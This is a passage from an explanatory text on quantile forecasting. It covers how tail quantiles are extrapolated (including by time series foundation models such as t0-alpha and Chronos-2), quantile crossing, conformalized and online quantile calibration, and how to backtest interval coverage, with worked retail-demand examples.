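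They kept the quantile regressions and changed only the second step. Their method spreads probability evenly between each pair of neighbouring quantiles and adds a normal tail at each end, fitted through the two outermost quantiles on that side. They estimated 19 levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, because four are too few to show a second peak.

To compare the methods, they drew samples from five known distributions and measured how far each fitted density was from the true one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The two methods performed about equally well on the three distributions with a single peak. With samples of 1,000 observations, the skewed t had a distance of 0.31 for a distribution with two peaks and 0.25 for one with three, while the interpolated version had distances of 0.00 and 0.03. More data didn't help the skewed t, whose distances were 0.30 and 0.26 with 100 observations. Fitting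 it to 19 quantiles instead of four also made little difference.

The two methods gave very similar estimates of expected shortfall for American GDP, so the central finding about financial conditions still held. But for 2008, the interpolated densities had several peaks, while the skewed t had one peak and a long lower tail. Statistical tests rejected a single peak most often in recessions, and mainly when the regressions included the financial index.

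It is less clear how reliable these peaks are. They were less pronounced in forecasts that used only data available at the time. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the peaks may reflect the choice of predictors, since a better predictor might move the whole distribution down in a recession instead of stretching or splitting it. When they added more predictors, the densities became a little more symmetric, though several peaks remained. In *Modeling and forecasting macroeconomic downside risk*, Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella (2023) use a skewed t distribution whose parameters change over time and find significant variation in skewness. That distribution can't have a second peak, so their result doesn't rule one out.

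The simulations do show that a skewed t is the wrong choice for checking whether a distribution has several peaks.

### The objection about the tails

One of the inventors of growth-at-risk later criticised its treatment of extremes. In *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025) prove that the method's two steps are inconsistent. If the extreme quantiles are linear functions of the predictors and the distribution is a skewed t, its tail weight must be the same under all conditions, but the second step estimates a new tail weight every quarter.

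If each quantile is a linear function of financial stress, the quantile for moderate stress is a weighted average of those for low and high stress. Suppose the tail is heavier under high stress. Far enough out, the heavier tail dominates the average, so moderate stress must have that heavier tail too, and the tail can't become gradually lighter as stress falls.

A constant tail weight also means that expected shortfall adds little information beyond the quantile. Far out in the tail, it is roughly the quantile multiplied by ν / (ν − 1), where ν is the skewed t's degrees of freedom. With ν = 3, for example, the multiplier is 1.5 whatever the state of the economy.

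Adrian, Sasaki and Wang therefore model the tails separately. They assume a Pareto tail, in which the probability of exceeding y falls as y^(−ν), and let ν depend on current growth and financial conditions. They estimate this relationship using only observations beyond a threshold, which they choose by how well the Pareto form fits those observations. They then combine ν with an estimate of the probability of crossing the threshold to calculate the more extreme quantiles.

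They tested both methods on year-ahead forecasts of American growth from 1895 to 2016, using only earlier data for each forecast. Over 488 quarters, growth should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile about 49 times. It did so 27 times with the old method and 48 times with the new one. Growth became much steadier after 1945, but the old method's ranges stayed about as wide as before, so they were too wide for most of the later period. The forecasts overlap because they look a year ahead but are made every quarter. One bad year can therefore produce several misses, which makes the count of 48 less precise than it looks.

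A forecaster can also avoid these problems by skipping the curve fitting and using a model that produces the whole predictive distribution directly. Caldara and colleagues use such a model and report that it does better than quantile regressions in the tails of inflation and financial variables, and about equally well for real activity such as industrial production. The model also makes assumptions, but they concern how the economy moves, and a forecaster can test them against more data than four quantiles.

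### When software fills in the tail

People who use forecasting software may not know that a quantile they requested came from an assumption. Meyer, Sole and colleagues examined this problem in their own product in *t0* (September 2026). Their report introduces a family of time series foundation models, which are large models that train on many series and can then forecast new ones without training on them. The first model, t0-alpha, produces quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

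Users can request any quantile level. The released package interpolates linearly between the five trained levels and returns the nearest trained quantile for levels outside their range, so a request for the 0.99 quantile returns the 0.9 quantile.

Meyer and colleagues measured coverage on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark whose 97 forecasting tasks come from fields such as energy, sales and health care. Linear interpolation worked well, with coverage off by at most 1.1 percentage points at the six interpolated levels they checked, compared with 1.3 at the trained levels. The intervals were slightly too narrow. The 80% interval, from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile, contained 78.4% of outcomes, and the 50% interval contained 47.8%.

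The results were very different outside the trained range. The table gives the share of outcomes at or below each requested quantile, first with the released package and then with exponential tails.

| Requested level | Released package | Exponential tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.02 | 10.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| 0.95 | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| 0.98 | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| 0.99 | 89.3% | 98.4% |

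A shop that stocked the package's "0.99 quantile" would run out on about one day in nine instead of one in a hundred.

The exponential tails required no new training. The idea comes from an earlier method that learns each tail's rate of decline, but Meyer and colleagues drew each tail through the two outermost trained quantiles on its side. For the upper tail, these are the 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles. Between them, the probability of exceedance falls from 25 to 10 percent, a factor of 2.5. It must fall by another factor of 10 to reach 1 percent. Since ln 10 / ln 2.5 is about 2.5, the 0.99 quantile is about 2.5 times as far above the 0.9 quantile as the 0.9 quantile is above the 0.75 quantile.

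This rule also improved accuracy. The pinball loss, divided by the size of the series, fell from 0.110 to 0.064 at level 0.01 and from 0.164 to 0.088 at level 0.99. But outcomes still fell beyond each of these two quantiles 1.6 times as often as they should. Meyer and colleagues say a learned rate of decline would probably reduce the remaining error.

They then compared t0-alpha with three other foundation models. Amazon's Chronos-2 was trained on 21 quantile levels, including 0.01 and 0.99. Datadog's Toto draws 256 samples from a predictive distribution and computes the quantiles from them. NXAI's TiRex produces the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 and, like t0-alpha's package, returns the nearest one for any level outside that range. The comparison used 12 of the 97 tasks, so the figures for t0-alpha differ a little from those above.

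| Model | At or below 0.01 quantile | At or below 0.05 | At or below 0.95 | At or below 0.99 | Inside 80% interval | Inside 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, released | 9.1% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 79.8% | 51.3% |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | 0.8% | 3.8% | 93.7% | 97.6% | 79.8% | 51.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.9% | 7.2% | 94.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% | 43.9% |
| TiRex | 9.9% | 9.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 50.9% |
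| Toto | 1.3% | 4.8% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 78.3% | 46.7% |

Chronos-2 had the best coverage at levels 0.95 and 0.99, but its inner intervals were the narrowest of the four models, and nearly 16 percent of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. TiRex's coverage was almost exact in the interior but badly wrong in the tails. Good coverage in one part of the distribution therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage in another, and a buyer who checks only the 80% interval would choose the wrong model for rare events.

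t0-alpha with exponential tails had the lowest pinball loss at level 0.01, at 0.048 compared with 0.071 to 0.072 for the others. At level 0.99, its loss of 0.114 was about the same as Toto's 0.112. Toto's sampling took about two hours on the 12 tasks, while the exponential tails need only a short calculation. Sampling is also limited at extreme levels, because only two or three of 256 samples can be expected to lie above the 0.99 quantile.

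These are averages over very different series. An extension based on inner quantiles also can't account for events those quantiles don't reflect. The same report includes a test by another company, Macrocosm, on Texas electricity prices. The 80% intervals of t0-alpha and its successor, t0-beta, contained only 74 and 75 percent of prices and missed the extreme spikes. t0-beta is trained at 21 quantile levels from 0.01 to 0.99, so requests in that range no longer need a tail assumption.

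### Choosing which levels to request

The best way to avoid relying on a completion method is to request the level that the decision needs. For the shop whose shortages cost nine times as much as its leftovers, that level is 0.9, and requesting it avoids the choice between 131 and 143 units. If the manager knows only that shortages cost between 5 and 15 times as much, she can request the quantiles at 0.83 and 0.94. If the order quantities at those two levels are close, she has little reason to find out the exact ratio.

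Sometimes a manager knows the value and needs the probability. If her van holds 140 units, it will be too small on some days, and she wants to know how often. From the nine quantiles, she can tell only that the chance of demand exceeding 140 is between 2.5 and 16.5 percent. She should ask the forecaster for that probability instead of working it out from the quantiles on either side.

Budgets and insurance depend on averages, which a list of quantiles does not provide. The forecaster should therefore state the mean as well. If shortages are expensive on days when demand exceeds the highest quantile, the forecaster should also state the average demand on those days.

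For rare events, the outermost level should be at least as extreme as the one used for the decision, and the user should check that the model was trained on it. But a more extreme level isn't always more informative, because fewer observations lie beyond it. Three years of daily records include about 110 days above the 0.9 quantile, five or six above the 0.995 quantile, and one above the 0.999 quantile. In *Quantile combination*, Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024) left out all levels below 0.1 and above 0.9 when they forecast quarterly American growth, because estimates for rarer events would have depended on one or two quarters. They then fitted a skewed t distribution to the 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent quantiles, so their more extreme quantiles depend on the shape that distribution assumes. This is reasonable for judging a whole distribution but not for planning around its worst 1 percent.

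If the user expects to extend the tail herself, three levels on that side are much better than two. It helps if the probability beyond them falls by the same factor each time, as with 0.9, 0.98 and 0.996, which leave 10, 2 and 0.4 percent above them. In an exponential tail, the two gaps between these quantiles are equal. If the outer gap is wider, the tail is heavier than exponential, and an exponential extension will set the extreme quantiles too low.

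Detecting several peaks in a distribution takes more quantile levels near the centre. Mitchell and colleagues got the best results with 19 levels. Four were too few to capture the distribution's shape, and with 99, the extra levels in the tails added noise. A shop that orders once a day from a single supplier doesn't need 19 quantiles, but one deciding whether to open a second till on busy days may want to know whether those days form a separate peak.

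## Producing quantiles at several levels

A forecaster can get quantiles from past errors, an assumed distribution, quantile regression, simulation or a pretrained model. In *Beyond Point Forecasts*, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested many kinds of methods on the same tasks and found that no approach was best across settings. The best choice depends largely on how much data the forecaster has and which levels the user needs.

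### Past forecast errors

The simplest method takes quantiles of past forecast errors and adds them to the new point forecast. If 97.5 percent of the shop's past errors (demand minus forecast) were 81 units or less, and tomorrow's point forecast is 90, the 0.975 quantile is 171.

In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024) apply this idea to the point forecasts of growth and inflation that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes each spring and autumn. For each country, variable and forecast horizon, they sort the absolute errors of the past 11 years. The sixth smallest is the half-width of the 50% interval, and the ninth smallest is the half-width of the 80% interval. Suppose the IMF forecasts growth of 1.5 percent, and these two errors are 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. The 50% interval then runs from 0.9 to 2.1 percent,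 and the 80% interval from 0.1 to 2.9 percent. If the intervals are narrower for next year than for this year, the method averages the two widths.

Absolute errors make every interval symmetric around the point forecast. Signed errors would allow asymmetry, but 11 errors are too few to estimate it well. If the IMF was too optimistic in most of those years, the whole 50% interval from signed errors could lie below the point forecast. In the data up to 2012, coverage with signed errors was sometimes about 10 percentage points worse than with absolute errors.

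Becker and colleagues then tested the method on 2013 to 2023. Coverage was close to nominal, and accuracy was similar to or better than that of three time series models. Of 24 statistical tests of equal accuracy, four favoured the IMF-based intervals and none favoured a model. The results are encouraging for such a simple method, but 11 years is a short test, and the seven economies are often hit by the same shocks. The method's advantage at the shortest horizon also disappeared when they used growth and inflation figures from the OECD instead of the IMF.

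One extreme year has little effect on these intervals. The collapse of 2020 contributes one large error among 11, so it can move the ninth smallest error by at most one place in the ranking. However, the intervals are equally wide in calm and turbulent times, until old errors drop out of the window. A symmetric interval would also be a poor fit for the shop's skewed demand.

### An assumed distribution

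A forecaster can instead choose a family of distributions, let its parameters depend on the available information, and read off any quantile. Ziel's model of Walmart sales works this way. So does ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a standard method for correcting weather forecasts. A weather service runs its model many times to produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, and EMOS turns this ensemble into a normal distribution with

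mean = a + b × ensemble mean, and variance = c + d × ensemble variance.

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) estimated the four coefficients separately for each location, using the latest 30 days of forecasts with known outcomes. Suppose the coefficients are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, and the ensemble has a mean of 20°C and a variance of 2. The predictive distribution then has a mean of 20.5°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. Its 0.975 quantile is 24.4°C and its 0.995 quantile is 25.7°C.

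Thirty days of data are too few to show directly what happens on one day in 200. The extreme quantiles therefore depend on the assumed normal distribution and are only as reliable as that assumption. A normal distribution would give some probability to negative amounts of rain, so for rain Asch and colleagues used an extreme value distribution and moved any probability it gave to negative amounts to exactly zero.

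### Quantile regression

In quantile regression, the forecaster writes each quantile as a formula with unknown coefficients and chooses the coefficients that give the lowest total pinball loss on past data. She does this separately for each level, without assuming a family of distributions.

Suppose the shop uses only whether tomorrow is a weekend day. The formula is a + b × weekend, where "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 otherwise. The best coefficients are a = 71 and b = 34 at level 0.25, and a = 94 and b = 49 at level 0.75. A weekend therefore raises the lower quartile by 34 units and the upper quartile by 49, and the regression estimates this difference without a separate equation for the spread. Neural networks or forests of decision trees can replace the formula when there are many predictors.

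This flexibility makes extreme levels hard to estimate, because few observations lie near them and no assumed distribution shape makes up for the missing data. Coverage can also be wrong at moderate levels. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, fitted the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles on 11 datasets. The resulting 90% intervals contained 88.5% of outcomes with neural networks and 92.6% with forests. They also cite a study of neural networks in which the actual coverage of 95% intervals fell well below 50% in some settings.

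### Simulating many futures

If a model describes how demand develops from day to day, the forecaster can run it 1,000 times with different random shocks and sort the results. The 0.975 quantile is then about the 975th smallest value.

Simulation is especially useful for totals. If the shop orders once a week, it needs quantiles of weekly demand, and adding up seven daily quantiles doesn't give them. The sum of seven 0.975 quantiles is usually too high, because seven very busy days rarely fall in the same week. The forecaster can instead add up the demand in each simulated week, sort the totals, and read the weekly quantiles from the sorted totals.

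Weather ensembles have far fewer runs than Toto's 256 samples, so they are even more limited in the extreme quantiles they can estimate. Even if 25 runs came from the right distribution, the actual weather would exceed the highest one time in 26, or 3.8 percent of the time, so the runs can't locate a 0.995 quantile. More runs reduce this problem, but Asch and colleagues note that even an infinitely large ensemble would differ from the true distribution if the model has structural errors.

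### Time series foundation models

All of these methods require building or fitting a model for the series. A time series foundation model can forecast without this step, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three foundation models with statistical methods and with neural networks trained for the task. On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, all three had a lower average pinball loss than every alternative.

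According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), developers usually train models to produce quantiles by minimising the pinball loss. The quantile levels are therefore part of the model's design. *It's TIME* (2026) evaluates 12 foundation models. Those with quantile outputs give nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, while the others draw 100 samples. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests 14 models, and these nine levels are the only ones that all of them support.

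This list includes only the median of the shop's nine levels, and the ends of the shop's 95% and 99% intervals lie outside its range. A few models predict more extreme quantiles. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports tests on 90%, 95% and 98% intervals against other models that support extreme quantiles, in which Chronos-2 had the best score in 23 of 24 comparisons. Its outermost levels, 0.01 and 0.99, are still less extreme than the shop's 0.005 and 0.995. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora-X*, give their model an output layer that can predict a quantile at any level. This removes the fixed list but doesn't make extreme outcomes more common in the training data.

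A foundation model is most attractive for a product with too little history to fit a separate model. If the shop has several years of records, it can compare the foundation model with one fitted to its own demand.

### When quantiles cross

Fitting each level separately can produce a contradiction. Suppose the shop sells cold drinks, and quantile regression gives these two lines, with temperature in degrees Celsius:

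- median = 50 + 2 × temperature
- 0.75 quantile = 44 + 3.2 × temperature

At 20 degrees, the median is 90 and the 0.75 quantile is 108. At 5 degrees, both are 60. At 0 degrees, the median is 50 and the 0.75 quantile is 44. This error, called quantile crossing, implies that demand has a 75 percent chance of being 44 or less but only a 50 percent chance of being 50 or less, which is impossible.

Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere. If most of the shop's records come from warmer days, both lines may fit well there but put the lower quantile above the higher one in a cold spell. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2006), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish two causes of crossing. Random error in the estimates can make the lines cross even if the formula is right, and more data will reduce this. If the formula is wrong, crossing can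 persist however much data there is.

Crossing is most likely when the levels are close together. Romano and colleagues found that separately fitted 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles crossed very rarely. Chang (2025), in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, works with 100 quantiles of school test scores and reports that, when the spread varies, at least one neighbouring pair can cross for more than 80 percent of observations.

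**Sorting.** The easiest remedy is to put the estimated quantiles in increasing order. At freezing point, the shop's median becomes 44 and its 0.75 quantile becomes 50. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true quantile curve than the original. If the true values are 48 and 56, sorting changes the errors from 2 and 12 units to 4 and 6, so the total error falls from 14 to 10 and the largest from 12 to 6. The proof applies to the whole curve, so an individual quantile can get worse, as the median does here.

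Sorting the quantiles doesn't correct a wrong formula. Chernozhukov and colleagues treat persistent crossing as a sign that the formula is wrong, and recommend using a more flexible one before sorting.

**Constraints during fitting.** The forecaster can also fit all levels together and require the quantiles to be in order for every observation. The result has the lowest total pinball loss of any set of lines that don't cross in the data. The number of constraints makes this difficult. Chang counts nearly seven million for 100 quantiles and 70,000 students. His method replaces the constraints with a penalty on crossings, which grows until the crossings almost disappear, and it takes five to ten minutes on a dataset of this size.

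Chang argues that if most cases need sorting, the forecaster is reconstructing the distribution instead of adjusting it. But in his own simulation, fitting the quantiles separately and then sorting them was much more accurate, with a typical error of 1.12 points compared with 3.56 for the constrained method. He considers the difference small next to the 10 to 15 points of measurement error in a standardised test. Sorting also produces ordered quantiles, however, so this simulation is no reason to prefer the constrained method. The constraints apply only to observed conditions, so the shop's lines could still cross on a day colder than any in its records.

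Some neural networks prevent quantiles from crossing by predicting one quantile and then the gaps above it, using a function that never returns a negative gap. For the shop, the network would output a median of 90 and gaps of 18, 10, 53 and 65, which give quantiles of 108, 118, 171 and 236. Each higher quantile includes all the gaps below it, so if the first gap is 10 units too large, every quantile above the median moves up by 10 unless a later gap makes up for it. Quantiles from a single distribution, set of past errors or set of simulations are also always in order.

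### Conformalized quantile regression

Ordered quantiles can still have the wrong coverage. Conformal prediction corrects an interval by measuring how far past outcomes fell outside similar intervals. Romano and colleagues combined it with quantile regression, so the corrected intervals still vary in width from case to case. For the shop's 95% interval, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Set aside some past days for calibration, say 199, and fit the lower and upper quantiles on the other days.
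2. Forecast an interval for each calibration day, and compute a score equal to the larger of (lower end − demand) and (demand − upper end). The score is positive if demand fell outside the interval and negative if it fell well inside.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n calibration days and a permitted miss rate of α, take the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here the rank is 0.95 × 200 = 190.
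4. Subtract this score from the lower end of tomorrow's interval and add it to the upper end.

The table gives three of the calibration days.

| Day | Forecast interval | Demand | Lower end − demand | Demand − upper end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 to 118 | 43 | 7 | −75 | 7 |
| Tuesday | 50 to 120 | 97 | −47 | −23 | −23 |
| Saturday | 85 to 190 | 204 | −119 | 14 | 14 |

Suppose demand fell outside the interval on 16 of the 199 days, and the 190th smallest score is 6. Tomorrow's interval then widens from 52–171 to 46–177. If the original intervals had been too wide, the 190th score would be negative and the interval would shrink.

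The correction works because of how tomorrow's score ranks among the calibration scores. Together they make 200 scores, and if tomorrow is like the calibration days, its score is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it is among the lowest 190 is therefore 190/200, or 95 percent, and demand falls inside the corrected interval exactly when this happens. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 95.5 percent here.

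Romano and colleagues compared several kinds of 90% interval on their 11 datasets, with 20 random splits of each. The table gives the averages, with lengths in multiples of the outcome's mean absolute value.

| Method | Average length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, quantile regression only | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| Neural network, conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |
| Neural network, point forecast with conformal interval | 2.16 | 89.9% |
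| Forest, quantile regression only | 2.23 | 92.6% |
| Forest, conformalized quantile regression | 1.41 | 90.3% |
| Forest, point forecast with conformal interval | 2.24 | 90.0% |

The intervals around point forecasts had nearly perfect coverage but were more than 50 percent longer than the conformalized ones, because they had the same length for every case. The comparison with uncorrected quantile regression is less direct, because Romano and colleagues tuned the levels of the conformalized forests to shorten the intervals but left the uncorrected forests at 0.05 and 0.95.

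### What the guarantee requires

The rank argument requires no assumptions about the forecasting model or the shape of the distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that even a very poor model gets the promised coverage, though its intervals are very wide.

But the argument requires exchangeability, which means that the 200 days would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but growing demand violates it because tomorrow is more likely than an earlier day to have an unusually high score. Calibrating on spring sales and forecasting for December has the same problem.

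The guarantee is also an average over cases, because the rank argument applies to a random day and does not apply to Saturdays in particular. A corrected interval, like the forecast that ignored the calendar, can have the right coverage overall and still miss too often at weekends. The manager could calibrate weekends separately, but collecting 199 weekend days takes almost two years.

A single correction also moves both ends by the same amount, so their miss rates can still differ. This matters to a shop that bases its order on the upper quantile alone. The alternative is to compute the scores and correction separately for each end. When Romano and colleagues did this, the average interval length for neural networks rose from 1.40 to 1.58, while coverage stayed about the same.

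### How much calibration data is enough

The algorithm needs a score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), so this rank can't be higher than n:

(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which simplifies to n ≥ 1/α − 1.

With fewer cases, the guarantee requires an infinitely wide interval.

| Correction | Miss rate α | Minimum calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 0.5 | 1 |
| 67% interval | 0.33 | 3 |
| 95% interval | 0.05 | 19 |
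| 95% interval, each end separately | 0.025 | 39 |
| 99% interval | 0.01 | 99 |
| 99% interval, each end separately | 0.005 | 199 |

Collecting 199 cases takes less than seven months with daily data and about two centuries with annual data. With the 11 errors used for the IMF forecasts, the highest coverage an interval can guarantee is 11/12, or 91.7 percent. By the same formula, an 80 percent interval needs the tenth smallest of the 11 errors. Becker and colleagues use the ninth, which guarantees only 9/12, or 75 percent.

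The minimum of 19 calibration days is enough for the guarantee, but the interval is not dependable because the correction equals the largest score, so one unusual day determines it. The guaranteed 95 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 days the shop might have drawn. If days are independent, there is a 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 percent, chance that all 19 scores are below the true 0.9 quantile of the scores, in which case the interval will cover less than 90 percent of future days. With 199 calibration days, the chance that a 95 percent interval will cover less than 90 percent of future days is below 1 percent.

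### Adapting when conditions change

Online versions replace the fixed correction with one that changes after every outcome. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) build on a simple version, the quantile tracker, which adds an offset to each quantile forecast. For level τ and step size η, it raises the offset by η × τ after a miss and lowers it by η × (1 − τ) after every other outcome.

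If the shop uses a step size of 4 units for its 0.975 quantile, each miss raises the offset by 3.9 units and each day without a miss lowers it by 0.1. One miss therefore cancels 39 such days, which matches the intended rate of one miss in 40. If a competitor closes and demand jumps, misses become frequent, and ten of them raise the quantile by almost 39 units.

This method doesn't need exchangeability. If demand always stays within R units of the original quantile forecast, and the offset starts at zero, coverage after T days is within (R + η)/(ηT) of the target. With R = 200 and η = 4, this bound is 5.1 percentage points after 1,000 days. With η = 40, it falls to 0.6 points, but every miss then raises the quantile by 39 units, so the shop's orders would swing widely. The guarantee still applies only to average coverage, so a forecaster could satisfy it by stating a quantile that is far too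 high on 39 days and far too low on the fortieth.

Running a separate tracker for each level brings back the crossing problem. On forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, Ding and colleagues found crossings at 87 percent of time steps. Sorting the quantiles before publishing them can ruin their calibration, because each tracker still learns from its own unsorted forecast instead of the published one. Ding and colleagues instead keep a hidden offset for each level, publish the ordered set of quantiles closest to those the offsets produce, and update each offset according to whether the published quantile covered the outcome. They prove that this method achieves the right long-run coverage at every level without crossing.

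They tested it on weekly forecasts from 15 teams for 50 American states, at 23 levels and up to four weeks ahead. Calibration improved for every team, and the pinball loss barely changed or fell slightly. The results were similar for wind and solar power forecasts at 490 sites in Texas.

### An application to AI weather forecasts

Asch and colleagues applied online conformal prediction to three global weather models: GenCast from Google DeepMind, NeuralGCM from Google Research and AIFS-ENS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast and AIFS-ENS rely on AI alone, while NeuralGCM combines it with physical equations. GenCast had 52 or 56 ensemble members, NeuralGCM had 51 and AIFS-ENS had 25. The study covered temperature near the ground and 12-hour rainfall from 2022 to 2024, with 2021 as the first calibration year.

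The main test used 90% intervals for five days ahead. The method started with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ensemble and moved both outwards or inwards by the same amount. It adjusted a target level and read the size of the correction from the past year's scores. With a step size of 0.01, a miss raised the target level by 0.9 percentage points, and a covered outcome lowered it by 0.1. Each outcome arrived five days after its forecast, so the update affected only forecasts issued after that. Every location, variable, lead time and interval level had its own correction.

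Most of the original intervals were too narrow. After correction, average coverage took only days to come within one percentage point of 90 percent, and about a month to come within 0.1 points. Coverage was also close to nominal at other levels and at lead times from 1 to 15 days. EMOS generally improved coverage too, but by less. The correction hardly changed the forecasts' continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the accuracy of a whole predictive distribution, so wider intervals didn't make the forecasts less accurate overall. The AIFS-ENS results are slightly weaker evidence, because the model's developers had fine-tuned it on data that included 2021 to 2023.

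In some very dry places, coverage remained too high. If both ends of the interval and the actual rainfall are zero, the interval can't be narrowed without becoming empty.

Extremes were a more serious problem. Asch and colleagues separately examined days when temperature or rainfall exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. For every model, the original intervals covered these days less well than ordinary ones. The correction improved average coverage of extreme temperatures but left it imperfect, and it barely helped with extreme rainfall. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to a subset of days chosen by their outcome, and a correction fitted to all days is based mostly on ordinary ones. AIFS-ENS forecasts, issued twice a week, would include only about 16 extreme days per location in three years if extremes occurred at their historical rate. Asch and colleagues suggest that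 correcting the upper and lower ends of the intervals separately would probably help.

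## Checking whether intervals cover as often as they claim

When a forecaster states a 95% interval every day, a user can check the intervals by counting how many of the past outcomes fell inside them. Bankers call this backtesting. The method is simple, but the counts can mislead in several ways, and checking forecasts of rare events takes far more cases than most users expect.

### Counting outcomes at each quantile

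The forecasts have to date from before the outcomes were known, because a model that has already learned from the test days will have intervals that fit those days too well. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department*, Arora, Taylor and Mak (2020) fitted their models to a British hospital's records from 2014 to 2017 and kept the 2018 records for evaluation.

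The outcome must also be demand, not sales. If the shop sells out of 108 units, the manager knows that demand exceeded the median of 90, but not whether it exceeded 118. She can check a quantile reliably only on days when she stocked more than that quantile.

The checker counts how many outcomes fell at or below each quantile and how many fell inside each interval. Suppose the shop's forecaster issued all nine quantiles on each of 400 days, and demand grew faster than she expected over that time.

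| Quantile level | Days with demand at or below the quantile | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.025 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.165 | 42 | 10.5% |
| 0.25 | 68 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 268 | 67% |
| 0.835 | 310 | 77.5% |
| 0.975 | 384 | 96% |
| 0.995 | 396 | 99% |

If demand never exactly equals a lower end, the 50% interval contains it on 268 − 68 = 200 days, which is exactly half. The 67% interval contains it on 268 days, the 95% interval on 380 and the 99% interval on 396. All four intervals have perfect coverage even though every quantile is too low, because the errors at the two ends of each interval cancel out. A shop that ordered the 0.75 quantile each day would have run out on 33% of days instead of 25%.

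Such patterns are easy to recognise on a plot with the nominal level on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Here, all nine points lie below it because the forecasts are too low. If the intervals were too narrow, the points would lie above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. On a plot of interval coverage alone, all four of this forecaster's points would lie on the diagonal.

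The checker should then repeat the count for separate horizons and groups. If a 95% interval covers 98 percent of outcomes one day ahead and 92 percent a week ahead, pooling equal numbers of each gives 95 percent and hides both errors. Pooling weekdays with weekends, or different stores, can hide errors in the same way. The checker should choose the groups in advance, since about one group in 20 will look unusual by chance, and define them by what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. An interval ending at 171 covers none of the days when demand turned out to be above 171, however good the forecast was.

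### How far a count can stray by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster won't get exactly 95 hits in every 100 cases. Each case counts as 1 if the outcome is inside the interval and 0 if it isn't. With true coverage p, the variance of that number is p(1 − p). The average over n independent cases has a variance n times smaller, so the standard error of observed coverage is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

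The table gives it in percentage points.

| True coverage | 100 cases | 400 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 67% | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the example above, demand was at or below the median on 40 percent of 400 days. That is four standard errors below the expected 50 percent, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Demand exceeded the 0.995 quantile on four days, and the forecaster expected two. A calibrated forecaster would have four or more such days about 14 percent of the time. The median shows clearly that the forecasts are too low, but the top quantile on its own would not.

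A 99% interval is hard to check with 100 cases, even though the standard errors in the table shrink towards the tail. It should miss only 1 percent of outcomes, and the standard error is as large as that miss rate. A true 99% interval has no misses in 100 cases with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. An interval that covers only 97 percent misses three times as often as stated, but still has at most one miss in 100 cases about 20 percent of the time. Finding no misses in 100 cases is good evidence only against true miss rates above about 3 percent, at which that result would have a probability below 5 percent.

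The precision of a coverage check depends on the expected number of misses. When misses are rare, the relative standard error of the miss rate is close to one divided by the square root of that number, or about 32 percent with ten expected misses. Expecting ten misses in each 0.5% tail of a 99% interval requires 10 / 0.005 = 2,000 cases, which is five and a half years of daily forecasts or 500 years of quarterly ones. Even then, a calibrated forecaster could easily have anywhere from 4 to 16 misses in one tail. A forecaster whose true miss rate there was double the stated rate would have more than 16 misses nearly four times in five, so 2,000 cases are usually enough to detect a doubling, but not a miss rate that is off by a quarter.

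### When cases depend on one another

These figures assume independent cases. A chain that forecasts demand at 40 shops for 50 days has 2,000 cases, but one unexpected heatwave can cause misses at most of the shops at once. Suppose the correlation between misses at any two shops on the same day is 0.2. The variance of observed coverage is then 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8 times as large as for independent cases. The 2,000 cases therefore give only as much precision as about 227 independent ones, and the chain would need 17,600 cases, or 440 days, to match the precision of 2,000 independent cases.

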